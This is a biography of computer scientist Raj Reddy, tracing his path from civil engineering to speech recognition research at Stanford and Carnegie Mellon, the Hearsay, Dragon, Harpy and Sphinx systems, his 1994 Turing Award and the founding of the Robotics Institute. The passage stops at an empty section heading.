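# Raj Reddy: a professional biography

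## From civil engineering in Madras to computer science at Stanford, 1958–1969

Raj Reddy (born 1937) is an Indian-born American computer scientist who has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 1969. He became known for his early work on speech recognition, and in 1994 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Edward Feigenbaum. Most of his research is in perceptual AI, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with hearing, seeing and moving rather than proving theorems or playing chess. He trained as a civil engineer and first used a computer at about 22.

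### Madras, Sydney and the DEUCE

Reddy grew up in Katur, a village of about 500 people near Madras (now Chennai), and earned his engineering degree in 1958 from the college in Guindy, Madras. In the *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy*, he told Markoff (2018) that able students in India at that time went into engineering or medicine, and that he did well in engineering without caring much about it. Many of his classmates went into government service to build dams and roads.

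He went instead to Australia, which offered internships to Indian graduates through the Commonwealth. Reddy and two classmates won places. He told Hsu (2021), in *Oral History of Raj Reddy*, that he arrived in December 1958 and spent a year with a ministry of roads and buildings. When the internships ended, one classmate left for England and the other joined a multinational company in India. Reddy enrolled for a master's degree in civil engineering at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, living on his savings from the internship.

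His teachers there were Stan Hall, who headed the department, and Bob Woodhead. Both had learned in England to use computers for structural calculations. Reddy calls them the first people to use computers in civil engineering, though only his word supports the claim. Engineers can describe the loads on a frame, and how its joints move under them, with simultaneous equations. For a large structure, the matrix of coefficients is too big to work through by hand, which made computers attractive. Reddy learned to program by watching the two men do it in the evenings, and never took a course.

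The university's machine was an English Electric DEUCE Mark II, a room-sized vacuum-tube computer that stored data as pulses travelling through mercury. English Electric had developed it from the ACE, a computer that Alan Turing designed. Reddy used a language called GIP (General Interpretive Program), whose only data type was the matrix. Even to add two numbers, he explained to Hsu, a programmer had to make each of them a matrix with one row and one column. Every instruction combined two matrices and put the result in a third. He wrote the steps on paper, punched them into cards and fed the cards to a reader. The mercury memory held about a thousand bytes by his recollection, so a long calculation did not fit. He split it into several programs, each of which punched its intermediate results onto cards for the next one to read. Few people on the campus knew about computers in 1959, and he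 could sign up for one half-hour or hour after another.

Programming held Reddy's interest as engineering had not. He told Markoff that a program either worked or didn't, and that when it didn't, he had a puzzle to solve.

### IBM Australia

IBM hired him because he had programmed a computer, which hardly any other applicant in Australia had done. The sources disagree about the year he started. The encyclopedia article *Raj Reddy* places the job after his master's degree in 1960. Reddy told Markoff that he spent "almost four years" at the company, but in the same answer he listed the years as all of 1961, all of 1962, and 1963 up to September, which is less than three years. A stay of three and a half years would have had to begin in the spring of 1960. Reddy told Hsu that he was still using the DEUCE in 1960, so a start late that year or early in 1961 seems most likely.

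His title was applied science representative. The post was technical and involved no selling, and much of the work turned out to be systems programming. IBM spent almost half of his first year training him, and he rates that education as highly as any he had received before. One of his customers was Ford, whose Australian factory needed every component in the right place at the right time, which was more a record-keeping problem than an engineering one. He also supported astrophysicists at the Australian National University and continued his research in structural engineering with Hall.

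At IBM he read whatever journals he came across, first about operations research and Monte Carlo methods (calculation by repeated random sampling), then about artificial intelligence. The AI papers were by Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, four of the field's founders. Simon had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. Reddy was not sure that intelligent machines were possible, but if they were, he wanted to take part. He had already ruled out a return to civil engineering, and he turned down IBM's suggestion that he work for the company in India.

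He applied only to Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (then the Carnegie Institute of Technology), because he knew of people working on AI there. He did not apply to MIT, where Minsky was, and could give Hsu no particular reason. Carnegie put him on a waiting list. Stanford admitted him without a fellowship, and he started there in September 1963.

### The vowel recogniser

Computer science at Stanford was still a programme within the mathematics department. Reddy asked to work on AI and got McCarthy as his adviser. He had hoped to avoid numerical analysis, the study of calculation by approximation, but had to take it. He says he was the only one of McCarthy's seven or eight students to pass the course.

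McCarthy had money from ARPA (later DARPA), the US defence research agency that paid for much of the early AI research at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Reddy told Markoff that the neighbouring Stanford Research Institute had to tell the agency what it would do before it was paid, while McCarthy's group could try anything its members thought of. Part of the money bought a PDP-1, an early interactive computer with a screen and keyboard. The other researchers went home at about five, and Reddy had the machine from six in the evening until eight in the morning. An hour on such a computer then cost about $1,000.

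The PDP-1 also had an analogue-to-digital converter, a device that turns the voltage from a microphone into numbers. McCarthy suggested that a student might use it to recognise speech, and Reddy volunteered, unaware that Bell Labs had studied speech since the 1930s. He knew Telugu, whose alphabet, like that of Sanskrit, groups letters by how the mouth makes the sound, and he credits that background for his decision to begin with vowels.

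*Experiments on Automatic Speech Recognition by a Digital Computer*, a memo from October 1964, describes how the program worked (Reddy, 1964). Reddy chose five of the eleven or so English vowels: those of "beat" (i), "bate" (e), "father" (a), "boat" (o) and "boot" (u). He wrote that he chose them because a speaker can easily hold them as continuous sounds, and he did not mention Telugu as a reason.

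When the sound passed a set loudness, the computer recorded a tenth of a second of it, taking a reading every 50 microseconds, or about 2,000 readings in all. The program then looked for one complete cycle of the voice. It drew a level line through the wave, marked each point where the wave crossed the line going up, and measured the gaps between these points. Any run of one to ten gaps could count as a cycle if its length corresponded to a pitch of 90 to 300 cycles per second and a neighbouring run matched it to within 1 per cent. The program chose from these candidates the kind of wave that filled the most time.

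The program then performed a Fourier analysis, which breaks a wave into pure tones. For each of the first 32 multiples of the pitch, it calculated a power, a² + b², where a and b are the amounts of cosine and sine at that frequency in the wave. Peaks in power mark the formants, the frequencies at which the air between the vocal cords and the lips resonates. Each vowel has its own formants because the tongue and lips change the shape of that column of air.

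The last step was a short rule. Let p be the pitch, f1 the strongest formant up to p + 1000, and f2 the strongest formant between p + 1000 and 3300, all in cycles per second.

- If f1 is above p/2 + 670, the vowel is "a".
- If not, and f2 is above 1660, the vowel is "e" when f1 is above p/4 + 375, and otherwise "i".
- In all remaining cases it is "o" when f1 is above 3p/8 + 425, and otherwise "u".

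Reddy's method was unusual in using pitch. In the standard theory, formants do not depend on pitch, but he found that different speakers' vowels overlapped less when he adjusted the boundaries for it. For a man speaking at 120 cycles per second, the boundary for "a" is 730, and for a child at 240 it is 790. Reddy reported a high degree of success with men, women and children, but gave no count of trials or errors. He also doubted that such a simple rule would still work with more sounds, and expected the effort to grow exponentially with their number.

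Another weakness emerged when Ivan Sutherland, who had written the pioneering drawing program Sketchpad and now managed research for ARPA, visited the laboratory. He said "ah" and "ee", and the computer identified both correctly. Then he whistled, and it reported "ee". Reddy told Hsu that everyone laughed and that he was chagrined. Reddy's rule had no test for "none of these", so it classified any sound that reached it as one of the five vowels.

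The answer "ee" also makes sense, although Reddy had noted in the memo that his pitch limits made the method unsuitable for whistling. The program accepted runs of up to ten cycles, and ten cycles of a whistle at 2,000 cycles per second last as long as one cycle of a voice at 200. A steady whistle could therefore pass for a voice with nearly all its power above 1660, the range the rule uses to identify "e" and "i".

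Reddy, recalling these events 57 years later, places them in the autumn of 1963. In his 1964 memo, he dated the start of the investigation to the summer of that year, after some exploratory work with a colleague. The memo is more reliable because he wrote it at the time. Sutherland's visit probably also took place in 1964.

### The thesis and connected speech

Reddy started with vowels as preparation for building a machine that could follow connected speech, meaning ordinary sentences spoken without a pause after each word. Machines of the 1950s had recognised small vocabularies, spoken by people whose voices they had been adjusted for. In the 1965 survey *Machine recognition of human language*, Lindgren found no machine that could handle continuous speech and thought one unlikely before 1970.

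The usual word recogniser compared the sound pattern of a whole word with stored patterns. That works when the list is short and the speaker stops between words. In continuous speech, nothing marks where one word ends, and a large vocabulary means too many patterns to store and compare. Reddy had sketched another approach at the end of his memo. The computer would cut a sentence into segments and match each one to the phoneme (a basic speech sound, of which English has about 40) it most resembled. It would then assemble the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 200 or so, using grammar to help choose between possibilities. A later stage would work out the meaning and reply. He thought knowledge of language was essential because people do badly when they listen to nonsense syllables.

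He also worked out that a five-second sentence would fill 50,000 words of memory, while the PDP-1 had about 20,000. Analyzing the sentence would take over 20 times as long as saying it.

The thesis that followed, *An Approach to Computer Speech Recognition by Direct Analysis of the Speech Wave*, runs to 144 pages and is dated September 1966, according to the catalogue in SAILDART, an online archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's files. Reddy told Markoff that its subject was connected speech. His program first divided the speech into segments, based on where the intensity of the sound held steady or changed, and then tried to identify each one. Other researchers credited the approach with some success. The order of work mattered because a program that identifies phonemes has to distinguish only some 40 sounds, however many words the speaker uses.

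However, it leaves a string of phonemes without spaces. Reddy and Robinson (1968), in *Phoneme-to-grapheme translation of english*, took up that problem on a newer computer, the PDP-6. They judged it unsolvable in general and offered solutions to parts of it under specific constraints. Most speech research in the following decade likewise gave up the general problem for a restricted one.

Vicens (1969) continued the work in another ARPA-funded Stanford thesis, *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, and the resulting program was named after both him and Reddy. Ritea and Kameny (1970), in *Introduction and Overview of the Vicens-Reddy Speech Recognition System*, called it unique because it treated speech recognition as a whole. Earlier programs had stopped at dividing the sound into phoneme groups or detecting phonemes in a given context. This one processed the signal, segmented it, labelled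 phoneme-like units, and then used the whole pattern of labels to find an entry in its dictionary, so the correct word could still be the best match when some labels were wrong.

### Hands, eyes and ears

Other members of the AI project had meanwhile connected the PDP-6 to a television camera and a mechanical arm, and by the autumn of 1967 the computer could find and stack blocks. Adding speech recognition let people direct the arm by voice. Reddy presented the combined system at the Fall Joint Computer Conference of 1968 in "A Computer with Hands, Eyes, and Ears", a paper written with McCarthy, the laboratory's executive director Les Earnest and others. Reddy told Markoff that a person could ask the computer to pick up the red block in the bottom right corner, and the arm would get it.

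*Hear Here*, a 15-minute film from March 1969, shows the progress of the speech work in two real-time demonstrations. In one, the computer learns to recognise phrases, and in the other, spoken commands control the hand and camera. This went well beyond naming five vowels, but it was still limited to blocks and commands, far from the open-ended speech that Lindgren had in mind.

Reddy's talk ran at the same time as Douglas Engelbart's famous demonstration of interactive computing, which Reddy was sorry to miss. According to Markoff, Earnest remained bitter that the Stanford work had received too little credit. Reddy did not share the grievance. He said Engelbart had shown what people could do with computers, whereas the AI laboratory was asking what a computer could do by itself. He has since come to think that people and machines working together are the more likely future.

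### The first PhD, and the way out of Stanford

Reddy was one of Stanford's first two PhDs in computer science, though he is sometimes described as the first. By his own account, he and his friend Bill McKeeman both finished in 1966 and had their oral examinations on the same day, Reddy in the morning and McKeeman in the afternoon. When Reddy claimed to be first, McKeeman pointed out that his own name was above Reddy's on the graduation list. There is better support for the narrower claim that Reddy was the first Stanford PhD from the AI project, since his is the earliest Stanford doctorate in SAILDART's list of the project's theses.

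The department, founded in 1965, needed teachers, and almost nobody held a doctorate in computer science. George Forsythe, who ran it, hired both men as assistant professors. Reddy mostly taught introductory programming. He extended his research from speech to vision, including work on face recognition with a student, Mike Kelly.

After three years the department voted unanimously to promote Reddy. But Stanford preferred not to keep its own PhDs. The dean, the mathematician Halsey Royden, had already made an exception to let Forsythe hire him, and now wanted him to spend a year elsewhere, after which he could return.

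Berkeley took four to six months to offer Reddy a tenured associate professorship. During the wait, Feigenbaum, who had joined the Stanford faculty and served on Reddy's thesis committee, told Newell that Berkeley was about to hire him. Newell telephoned Reddy and asked him to visit Carnegie Mellon for a day. Reddy landed on a Wednesday evening, met Newell, Simon and the computer scientist Alan Perlis on Thursday, and had an offer on Friday morning. Reddy gave this account to Markoff, but he told Hsu more plainly that he had applied to Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and perhaps Irvine.

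The speed impressed him, but he says he went mainly to work with Newell and Simon, whose papers he had read at IBM. He drove to Pittsburgh with his family in 1969. Several of his students followed and finished their Stanford degrees from there. Reddy later turned down chances to return to Stanford because he was enjoying himself where he was.

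## Speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon and the 1994 Turing Award

Newell and Simon worked on problem solving and wanted someone else to take on perceptual AI. Reddy told Markoff that they hired him to do this, which he wanted to do anyway, and promised him whatever he needed. In about 1975, when the department had just received a second PDP-10, a large computer meant for everyone to share, Reddy asked Newell for sole use of it for six months to a year, and Newell agreed.

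Speech took priority because ARPA was ready to fund it. Reddy told Hsu that he and several others had argued for a large programme, and that the agency asked them what they could achieve in five years with serious funding. Newell chaired the study group that wrote the answer.

### The 1971 targets

The group finished its report in 1971, and Newell, Barnett and Forgie (1973) reissued it as a book, *Speech understanding systems*. Fifty years later Reddy recalled the goal as 1,000 words at "90 percent accuracy or 95 percent accuracy" and was not sure which. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reprinted the actual targets. A successful system would:

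- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American, in a quiet room with a good microphone
- need only slight tuning for each speaker
- handle a slightly selected vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task
- make less than 10 per cent semantic error
- run in a few times real time on a computer that executes 100 million instructions per second
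- be ready to demonstrate in 1976, with a "moderate chance of success".

A sentence counted as semantically correct if the system produced the right database query, even if it misheard a word. Reddy took "a few times" in the speed target to mean three, which allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

The artificial grammar helped greatly to make the job feasible. In free conversation almost any word can follow any other, but a grammar written for one task may allow only a few dozen words at each point. But few people had experience with connected speech, which Reddy had taken up in his 1966 thesis. ARPA funded several groups to pursue the same targets, including Carnegie Mellon, the Cambridge firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

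The study group had also recommended that systems draw on many more kinds of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound through phonemes and words to meaning. Reddy's group tried several ways of combining them, which Reddy (1977) described in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. He counted 10 to 15 design decisions with 3 to 10 workable options each, which gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affected one another, so nobody could test them one at a time. The group therefore built complete systems that it expected to throw away.

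### Hearsay and the blackboard

Reddy built Hearsay-I with Lee Erman, Richard Fennell, Bruce Lowerre and Richard Neely, and they demonstrated it in June 1972. It was made up of knowledge sources, separate program modules that each handled one aspect of speech, such as its sounds, its grammar or the subject under discussion. Modules for sounds and for chess had no common representation, so the modules did not exchange information directly. Each one wrote its guesses in a shared memory, called the blackboard, where the others could test them and add their own.

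Chess was one of the test tasks. If a player opens the game with "pawn to king four" and the computer recognizes only "to king four", the sound module might list "pawn", "queen" and "bishop" as candidates for the missing word. Only one of White's 20 legal opening moves ends on that square, and it is a pawn move, so the chess module can rule out the other two words however well they match the sound. Later in a game there are about 35 legal moves on average, still far fewer than the sentences the vocabulary could form.

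On chess, Hearsay-I got 21 per cent of sentences and 7 per cent of words wrong, compared with 69 and 45 per cent across all its tasks. Knowledge of the board explains only part of that gap, since Reddy also credited careful training for the task.

Erman, Victor Lesser, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Reddy then built Hearsay-II, the group's main project for the rest of the programme. Erman and Lesser had come with Reddy from Stanford, and Hayes-Roth had moved from Michigan because he felt he was making little progress there. Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of computer science papers. Its blackboard had a level for each size of unit, from short segments of sound to syllables, words and phrases. Every guess had a start time, an end time and a rating, and a scheduler selected which guess to pursue next.

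Erman and colleagues describe how the program processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It built competing phrases beginning "are Reddy or" and "are Reddy and", and rated them highly enough to keep for a while. It dropped them when it could find nothing better to add, then accepted the correct sentence and turned it into an instruction to narrow a list of papers to those two authors.

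The program had to keep so many competing guesses because its first guesses were poor. Working from sound alone, it proposed only about three-quarters of the words the speaker had said, and each correct word had some 20 competitors for the same stretch of sound. The scheduler helped a good deal. In one experiment, the system got 29 per cent of sentences wrong when it followed the most promising guesses first, and 48 per cent when it followed them in no particular order, which also took more than twice as long.

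### Dragon and the hidden Markov model

James and Janet Baker, a married couple, were doctoral students at Rockefeller University in New York, where nobody could supervise work on speech. They asked to transfer but did not want to start over. Reddy persuaded his department head, Joe Traub, to excuse them from repeating courses and qualifying examinations.

James Baker proposed replacing the separate experts with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observed output of a sequence of hidden states and finds the most likely sequence. Reddy recalls telling him, "I don't think it's going to work, Jim," but also telling him to try it. The system, called Dragon, first ran in April 1974. Reddy told Hsu that both Bakers worked on it, although his own 1977 paper credits only James.

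In a model of this kind, a state might stand for one sound at one place in one word. Let S(j, t) be the score of the best path that ends in state j after t slices of sound. Then

S(j, t) = b(j, t) × the largest value, over all states i, of S(i, t − 1) × a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, t) is the probability that state j would produce the sound in slice t. Dragon took a slice every hundredth of a second. At each slice it needed to store only the best path into each state, because a worse path into the same state could never end up better. The work therefore grew with the number of states rather than with the far larger number of possible sentences, and the program ended with the best path the model allowed.

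Others shared Reddy's scepticism. Linguists knew that no natural language fits a grammar this simple, in which the next step depends only on the present state. AI researchers doubted that it could represent meaning. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), Reddy, Xuedong Huang and James Baker gave the reply that eventually won acceptance. The model uses a Markov process to approximate language, without assuming that language is one. If some of the history matters, such as the previous word, the designer can give each version of that history its own state.

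Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69 per cent for Hearsay-I. This showed that Baker's approach was promising, but Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower because it examined every path.

### Harpy and beam search

After Baker finished, Reddy suggested to another student, Bruce Lowerre, that he could get almost the same result for a tenth of the work. Reddy based the argument on Simon's finding that people settle for a good enough choice because they cannot weigh every fact. He also had the example of colleagues who wrote chess programs and had to decide which lines of play to ignore.

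Lowerre's system, Harpy, took its structure from Dragon. Before recognition began, a compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the sound changes where words meet into one network, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. For a vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy left out Dragon's transition probabilities and added up how well each segment of sound matched each node. It took from Hearsay the method of following only promising guesses.

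It did this with beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial answers at each step and discards the rest. In an invented example of this trade-off, a speaker says "spell Newell" but mumbles the first word. The grammar allows three opening words, each with three possible next words, and the computer scores every word out of 10 for how well it matches the sound.

| Opening word | Score | Possible next words | Best total |
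|---|---|---|---|
| tell | 9 | Ann 4, Bob 3, Tom 2 | 13 |
| sell | 7 | cars 5, maps 3, corn 1 | 12 |
| spell | 4 | Newell 10, Simon 2, Perlis 1 | 14 |

An exhaustive search scores all 3 opening words and all 9 successors, 12 comparisons in total, and correctly picks "spell Newell" with 14 points. If the program instead discards any opening more than 3 points behind the leader, it keeps "tell", which leads with 9, and "sell", which has 7, but drops "spell". It then makes only 6 further comparisons, 9 in all, and wrongly picks "tell Ann" with 13 points. It never scores "Newell", which would have fitted well. A margin of 5 points would have kept the right answer, but in this example it would also have kept all three openings and so saved no comparisons.

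The savings multiply with every word in a long sentence. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 per cent of its network. It kept no fixed number of paths, although Reddy described the method to Hsu as keeping 10 choices out of 100. As in the example, it kept every path within a set margin of the best one, and Lowerre chose that margin by trial. Harpy kept few paths when one word was clearly ahead, but it kept many and slowed down when several words sounded alike.

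### The 1976 results

Harpy was first shown publicly in September 1976, at the end of the five years. The figures below come from a 1979 comparison that Erman and colleagues reprinted. SDC is the System Development Corporation, and HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") is BBN's system. The fourth column gives the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point, and the last gives millions of instructions per second of speech.

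| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Next words allowed | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | not set | many | not set | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

BBN's system misunderstood more than half of its sentences, and SDC's misunderstood three-quarters. These results are inconsistent with Reddy's claim, made in both interviews, that nearly every group met the goal and that the systems differed mainly in speed. SRI does not appear because its system never ran on real speech from end to end; its researchers had to simulate the part that recognised words.

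Whether Hearsay-II met the target is less clear. With the easier grammar, it made two mistakes in 22 sentences (9 per cent), and a third would have put it over the limit. It was also tested with only one speaker, while the target required many. Reddy's 1977 paper reports about 16 per cent semantic error for the same grammar, on roughly 100 sentences from the training material. Erman and colleagues, including Reddy, concluded that only Harpy clearly met the specifications, which went against their own interest because most of them had spent years on Hearsay-II.

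The test conditions still favored Harpy more than the comparison suggests. BBN's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point, which made every word harder to identify. Harpy and Hearsay-II had also adjusted to each speaker with 20 training sentences, as the targets permitted, while the other two had used none. These tests don't show how Harpy would have done on BBN's travel-planning task, because only Harpy and Hearsay-II were tested on the same task and data.

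Erman and colleagues gave three reasons why Harpy won that contest. Its search needed so little computation that it could keep a path with a few bad scores, whereas Hearsay-II had to prune earlier and more often discarded the right path. It had better rules for how words run together. And because each test took less computation, Lowerre could debug it more thoroughly. Only the first is a real difference in design. Reddy wrote in 1977 that even Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet ARPA's targets, given what the group had since learned about the sounds of speech.

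His later recollections of the systems' speeds are also inaccurate. He told Markoff that the Carnegie Mellon systems were 100,000 times faster than some of the others, but the largest difference in the table, between Harpy and HWIM, is about 18 to 1. He told Hsu that Harpy worked in real time. In 1977 he wrote that the group's systems usually ran slower than real time, though a colleague had a version of Harpy running faster than real time on several tasks by splitting the work among many processors.

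Harpy still beat its targets, with half the permitted error rate and a tenth of the permitted computing. Reddy called the project one of the few times a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget. The blackboard did better outside speech, and by 1980 other researchers had adapted it to interpret images and work out the structure of proteins. Harpy's method was harder to extend because its builders had to fit every new kind of knowledge into one network that grew quickly with the language.

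### Sphinx and speakers it had never heard

Reddy was bothered that Harpy needed training sentences from each speaker, since people understand strangers without any. Harpy worked without them only on a very small vocabulary. Using one set of sound patterns for all speakers, it misidentified 7 per cent of the digits spoken by 20 people, including 10 new speakers, compared with 2 per cent when it was tuned to each speaker.

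Most of the group still believed that progress would come from writing down more of what experts knew about speech. Reddy had some reason to doubt the experts. In the mid-1970s he had invited five distinguished phoneticians to transcribe sentences in languages such as Swahili and Marathi, and they could listen as often as they liked. By his account they agreed only about 66 per cent of the time.

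In the 1980s a doctoral student, Kai-Fu Lee, asked to build a purely statistical recogniser. Reddy again thought it might fail and again told him to try, while other members of the group built a knowledge-based system called Angel. Reddy now describes this way of working as "when in doubt, sprout." He had defended it in 1977 by comparing it to beam search, arguing for pursuing a few approaches in parallel when several look promising.

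Lee's system, Sphinx, returned to Baker's hidden Markov models and trained them on recordings of many people, so that the models captured how voices vary. Reddy and his co-authors date Sphinx to 1987 and credit it with introducing speaker-independent recognition of continuous speech with a large vocabulary. That claim is sound, but at one point they also call it the first system to recognise speech from any speaker, which is too broad given Harpy's digit recognition and the vowel program of 1964. Sphinx's successor, Sphinx-II, let similar states share their statistics so that each estimate used more data, and it had the highest accuracy in the government's 1992 evaluation.

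Several of Reddy's students took the technology into industry. Lee went to Apple and later worked for Microsoft and Google, and Huang led speech work at Microsoft. The Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which spent 15 years on the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. According to Reddy, they sold the company for $650 million to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian firm whose collapse cost them much of the money.

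### The Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Reddy and Feigenbaum the 1994 Turing Award for designing and building "large scale artificial intelligence systems" that showed the field's practical importance and commercial potential. Feigenbaum's share was for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems in one narrow subject. His best-known expert system, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

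The Turing Award citation does not mention speech. When Markoff asked whether the award rested on Hearsay, Harpy and Sphinx, Reddy said yes and that there was nothing else to add. He regards the award as a prize for the accumulated work, which had shown that a computer could recognise connected speech with a large vocabulary. Markoff did not list Dragon, although both Harpy and Sphinx depended on it.

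The commercial part was still mostly unrealized in 1994. Reddy had predicted in 1976 that a connected-speech system costing $20,000 would be possible within ten years, but it took longer. Later he was too pessimistic. He told Markoff that as recently as 2000 he would have said no machine would understand spontaneous speech from the general public in his lifetime.

Reddy credits computing power, rather than new ideas, for proving him wrong. In his view, the algorithms are the ones his field had 30 or 40 years earlier, but a million times more computing power lets programs learn from huge amounts of data. In a fuller explanation published in 2014, Reddy, Huang and Baker called the statistical framework the main driver, supported by data and computing. They also reported that neural networks with many layers had sharply reduced errors when they replaced older statistical models for scoring sounds.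 Reddy responds by pointing to Geoffrey Hinton's work on such networks at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, whose results he remembers as disappointing year after year until computers became fast enough to train the networks.

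## Founding the Robotics Institute and leading the School of Computer Science, 1979–1999

While continuing his speech research, Reddy took on a second job that he did not think he could do himself. In the late 1970s, Carnegie Mellon's president, Richard Cyert, returned from Washington, where people worried that Japan was using robots to overtake American industry. Cyert called a meeting and asked what the university was doing in robotics.

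Reddy told Markoff that the university had some work to show in vision, speech and other areas, but was spending only about $1 million a year on it. By his account, he and his colleagues said it should spend $10 million to $100 million to have a real effect on the world. The Robotics Institute's history records a smaller request, for five to ten faculty members and $2 million to $5 million a year. Reddy dates the request to 1977 or 1978, while the history dates it to the autumn of 1978 or the spring of 1979. The smaller sum is probably nearer to what Cyert heard, because it is close to what he then helped to raise.

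### The first money and the first hires

Cyert took Reddy to the Pentagon, where Admiral Albert Baciocco of the Office of Naval Research promised support. Cyert also arranged a meeting with Tom Murrin, a senior executive at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse. By Reddy's account, Murrin listened to a presentation and committed $5 million over five years without seeing a written proposal. Reddy told Markoff that the Navy gave a similar amount, and told Hsu that it gave $1 million a year for autonomous systems, which would total $5 million if the payments lasted five years.

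The institute's history also puts the Westinghouse grant at $5 million but gives no figure for the Navy. However, the Robotics Institute's 2012 notice of Murrin's death puts the Westinghouse grant at $3 million. Jared Cohon, the university's president, gave the same lower figure at the 25th anniversary, according to *Robotics Institute Founders Honored Oct. 13* in Carnegie Mellon Today. Murrin may have promised $5 million and paid $3 million, or the lower figure may cover only a first grant. The history can't settle the matter because it was written at least 45 years after the event and may rest on Reddy's memory. The institute had about $2 million a year in new money if Westinghouse gave $5 million, or about $1.6 million a year if it gave $3 million over the same five years. Either amount is a fifth or less of the minimum Reddy says he asked for.

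The institute opened in October 1979 with Reddy as director. He told Markoff that he knew roughly what he wanted to do but was "not competent" to do it himself, so his main task was to find people who were. Angel Jordan, the dean of engineering, chose the engineers, and the university counts Jordan and Murrin as founders alongside Reddy. Arthur Sanderson served as co-director, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he later headed a department.

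The first group had about ten people. Paul Wright and Fritz Prinz came from mechanical engineering, and Hans Moravec was among the younger recruits. Takeo Kanade, a computer vision expert from Japan, built up the institute's work in that field. Red Whittaker, like Reddy, had trained as a civil engineer. His department was not going to promote him because he published no papers, but Reddy said this didn't matter and hired him. Whittaker later helped develop a robot that inspected the damaged nuclear plant at Three Mile Island. Carnegie Mellon University's *How CMU Built a World-Leading Robotics Ecosystem* lists it among the institute's first machines to work outside the laboratory.

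### Factories without workers

The institute began with two themes, autonomous vehicles and factory automation. The early goal for factories was "lights-out" manufacturing, in which no one works on the floor and the lights can stay off. Reddy now calls that "probably a bad design" and explains why with a story about Ford.

In the mid-1980s Ford made the fenders for its new car, the Taurus, on a fully automatic line. Reddy half-jokingly told Markoff that Ford had followed Carnegie Mellon's advice. The car was selling very well when one machine broke down and stopped the whole line. Ford had left no space for a person to do that machine's work. The manager needed fenders, so he replaced the automation with people.

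Suppose, for example, that a line has ten machines in a row, each out of order 2 per cent of the time, and that breakdowns are independent. All ten are working only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰), so the line stands still for almost a fifth of the time even though each machine is fairly reliable. If a worker can take over from a broken machine at half speed, the line keeps producing through most of those stoppages.

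Reddy concluded that machines should do the boring, difficult and dangerous work with a person still present. He is the only source for the story, and the fault he describes is specific to one kind of layout. A stock of spare parts between machines would also have kept the line running for a while.

### The NASA study

Reddy had already faced the question of how much to leave to machines when he worked on a study for NASA, which wanted to know what artificial intelligence might do for it. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired the study, and Reddy became vice-chairman, "by accident" as he puts it. Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT were also members. Reddy told Markoff that the group met between 1976 and 1978, in parallel with the talks about the institute, and published its report in 1979.

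He recalls that the group recommended sending both people and robots into space. A rover could explore by itself, but mining or settlement might need people on site. He also describes an idea for "90% self-replicating" machines. Nobody knew how to land a package on the Moon that would build a whole factory from local material. A mission might instead carry the few parts too hard to make there and have the machines produce the rest.

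Two projects in Pittsburgh took up parts of this idea. Prinz asked whether a lathe could make a copy of itself, with some human help. Wright worked on "parts on demand", a service where anyone could send in a design and get the finished part back the next morning. Prinz also used stereolithography, which builds solid objects out of plastic, to make small statues of people, each taking one to three days. Reddy calls this the first demonstration of 3D printing and dates it to 1987 or 1988. But he also says that stereolithography had just come out, so its makers had presumably demonstrated it earlier.

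### Vehicles and military money

The vehicle work needed more money than the founding grants could supply. DARPA had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of computing research with military uses, and Reddy and his colleagues persuaded the agency that self-driving vehicles belonged in it. Finding room was harder. Reddy told Hsu that he remembers Whittaker working in the snow in 1984 on a vehicle called Navlab because there was no space for it indoors. Reddy brought the president to look and asked for space.

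Whittaker pursued one approach to driving, while Chuck Thorpe and others tried to get a computer to learn the important features of camera images. Each side saw the other as a competitor. Reddy told both to do what they wanted and not to try to stop each other, much as he had let Hearsay, Dragon and Harpy run side by side.

The best-known result came in July 1995, when two researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. A computer used a camera to track the road and steered for about 98 per cent of the 2,850 miles. The two men steered the rest and worked the accelerator and brakes throughout. The trip, mostly on highways, was a long and successful test of keeping to a lane, which is a small part of driving. Reddy, who was dean by then, had contributed through funding and hiring a decade earlier. He told Markoff that it took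 20 years to demonstrate a system that could really drive itself, because computers were too slow.

Some colleagues disliked relying on military funding. Geoffrey Hinton was uneasy that DARPA paid for the computers he used, through general grants held by Reddy or Newell, and Reddy says the university lost him for that reason. The theorist Ravi Kannan had similar objections and also left. Reddy told them that the government would spend the money somewhere, and that basic research was a better use for it than weapons. That is a fair point about spending, but it doesn't address an objection to taking part. Reddy told Hsu that he was happy to work on technology with both military and civilian uses, such as software that would let an idle defence plant make tanks one day and Toyotas the next.

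The university adopted a rule against classified research. Companies then complained that the rule stopped them from keeping trade secrets, and the two sides agreed to delay publication by a year or two. The companies' own data stayed private.

### The doctorate and the handover

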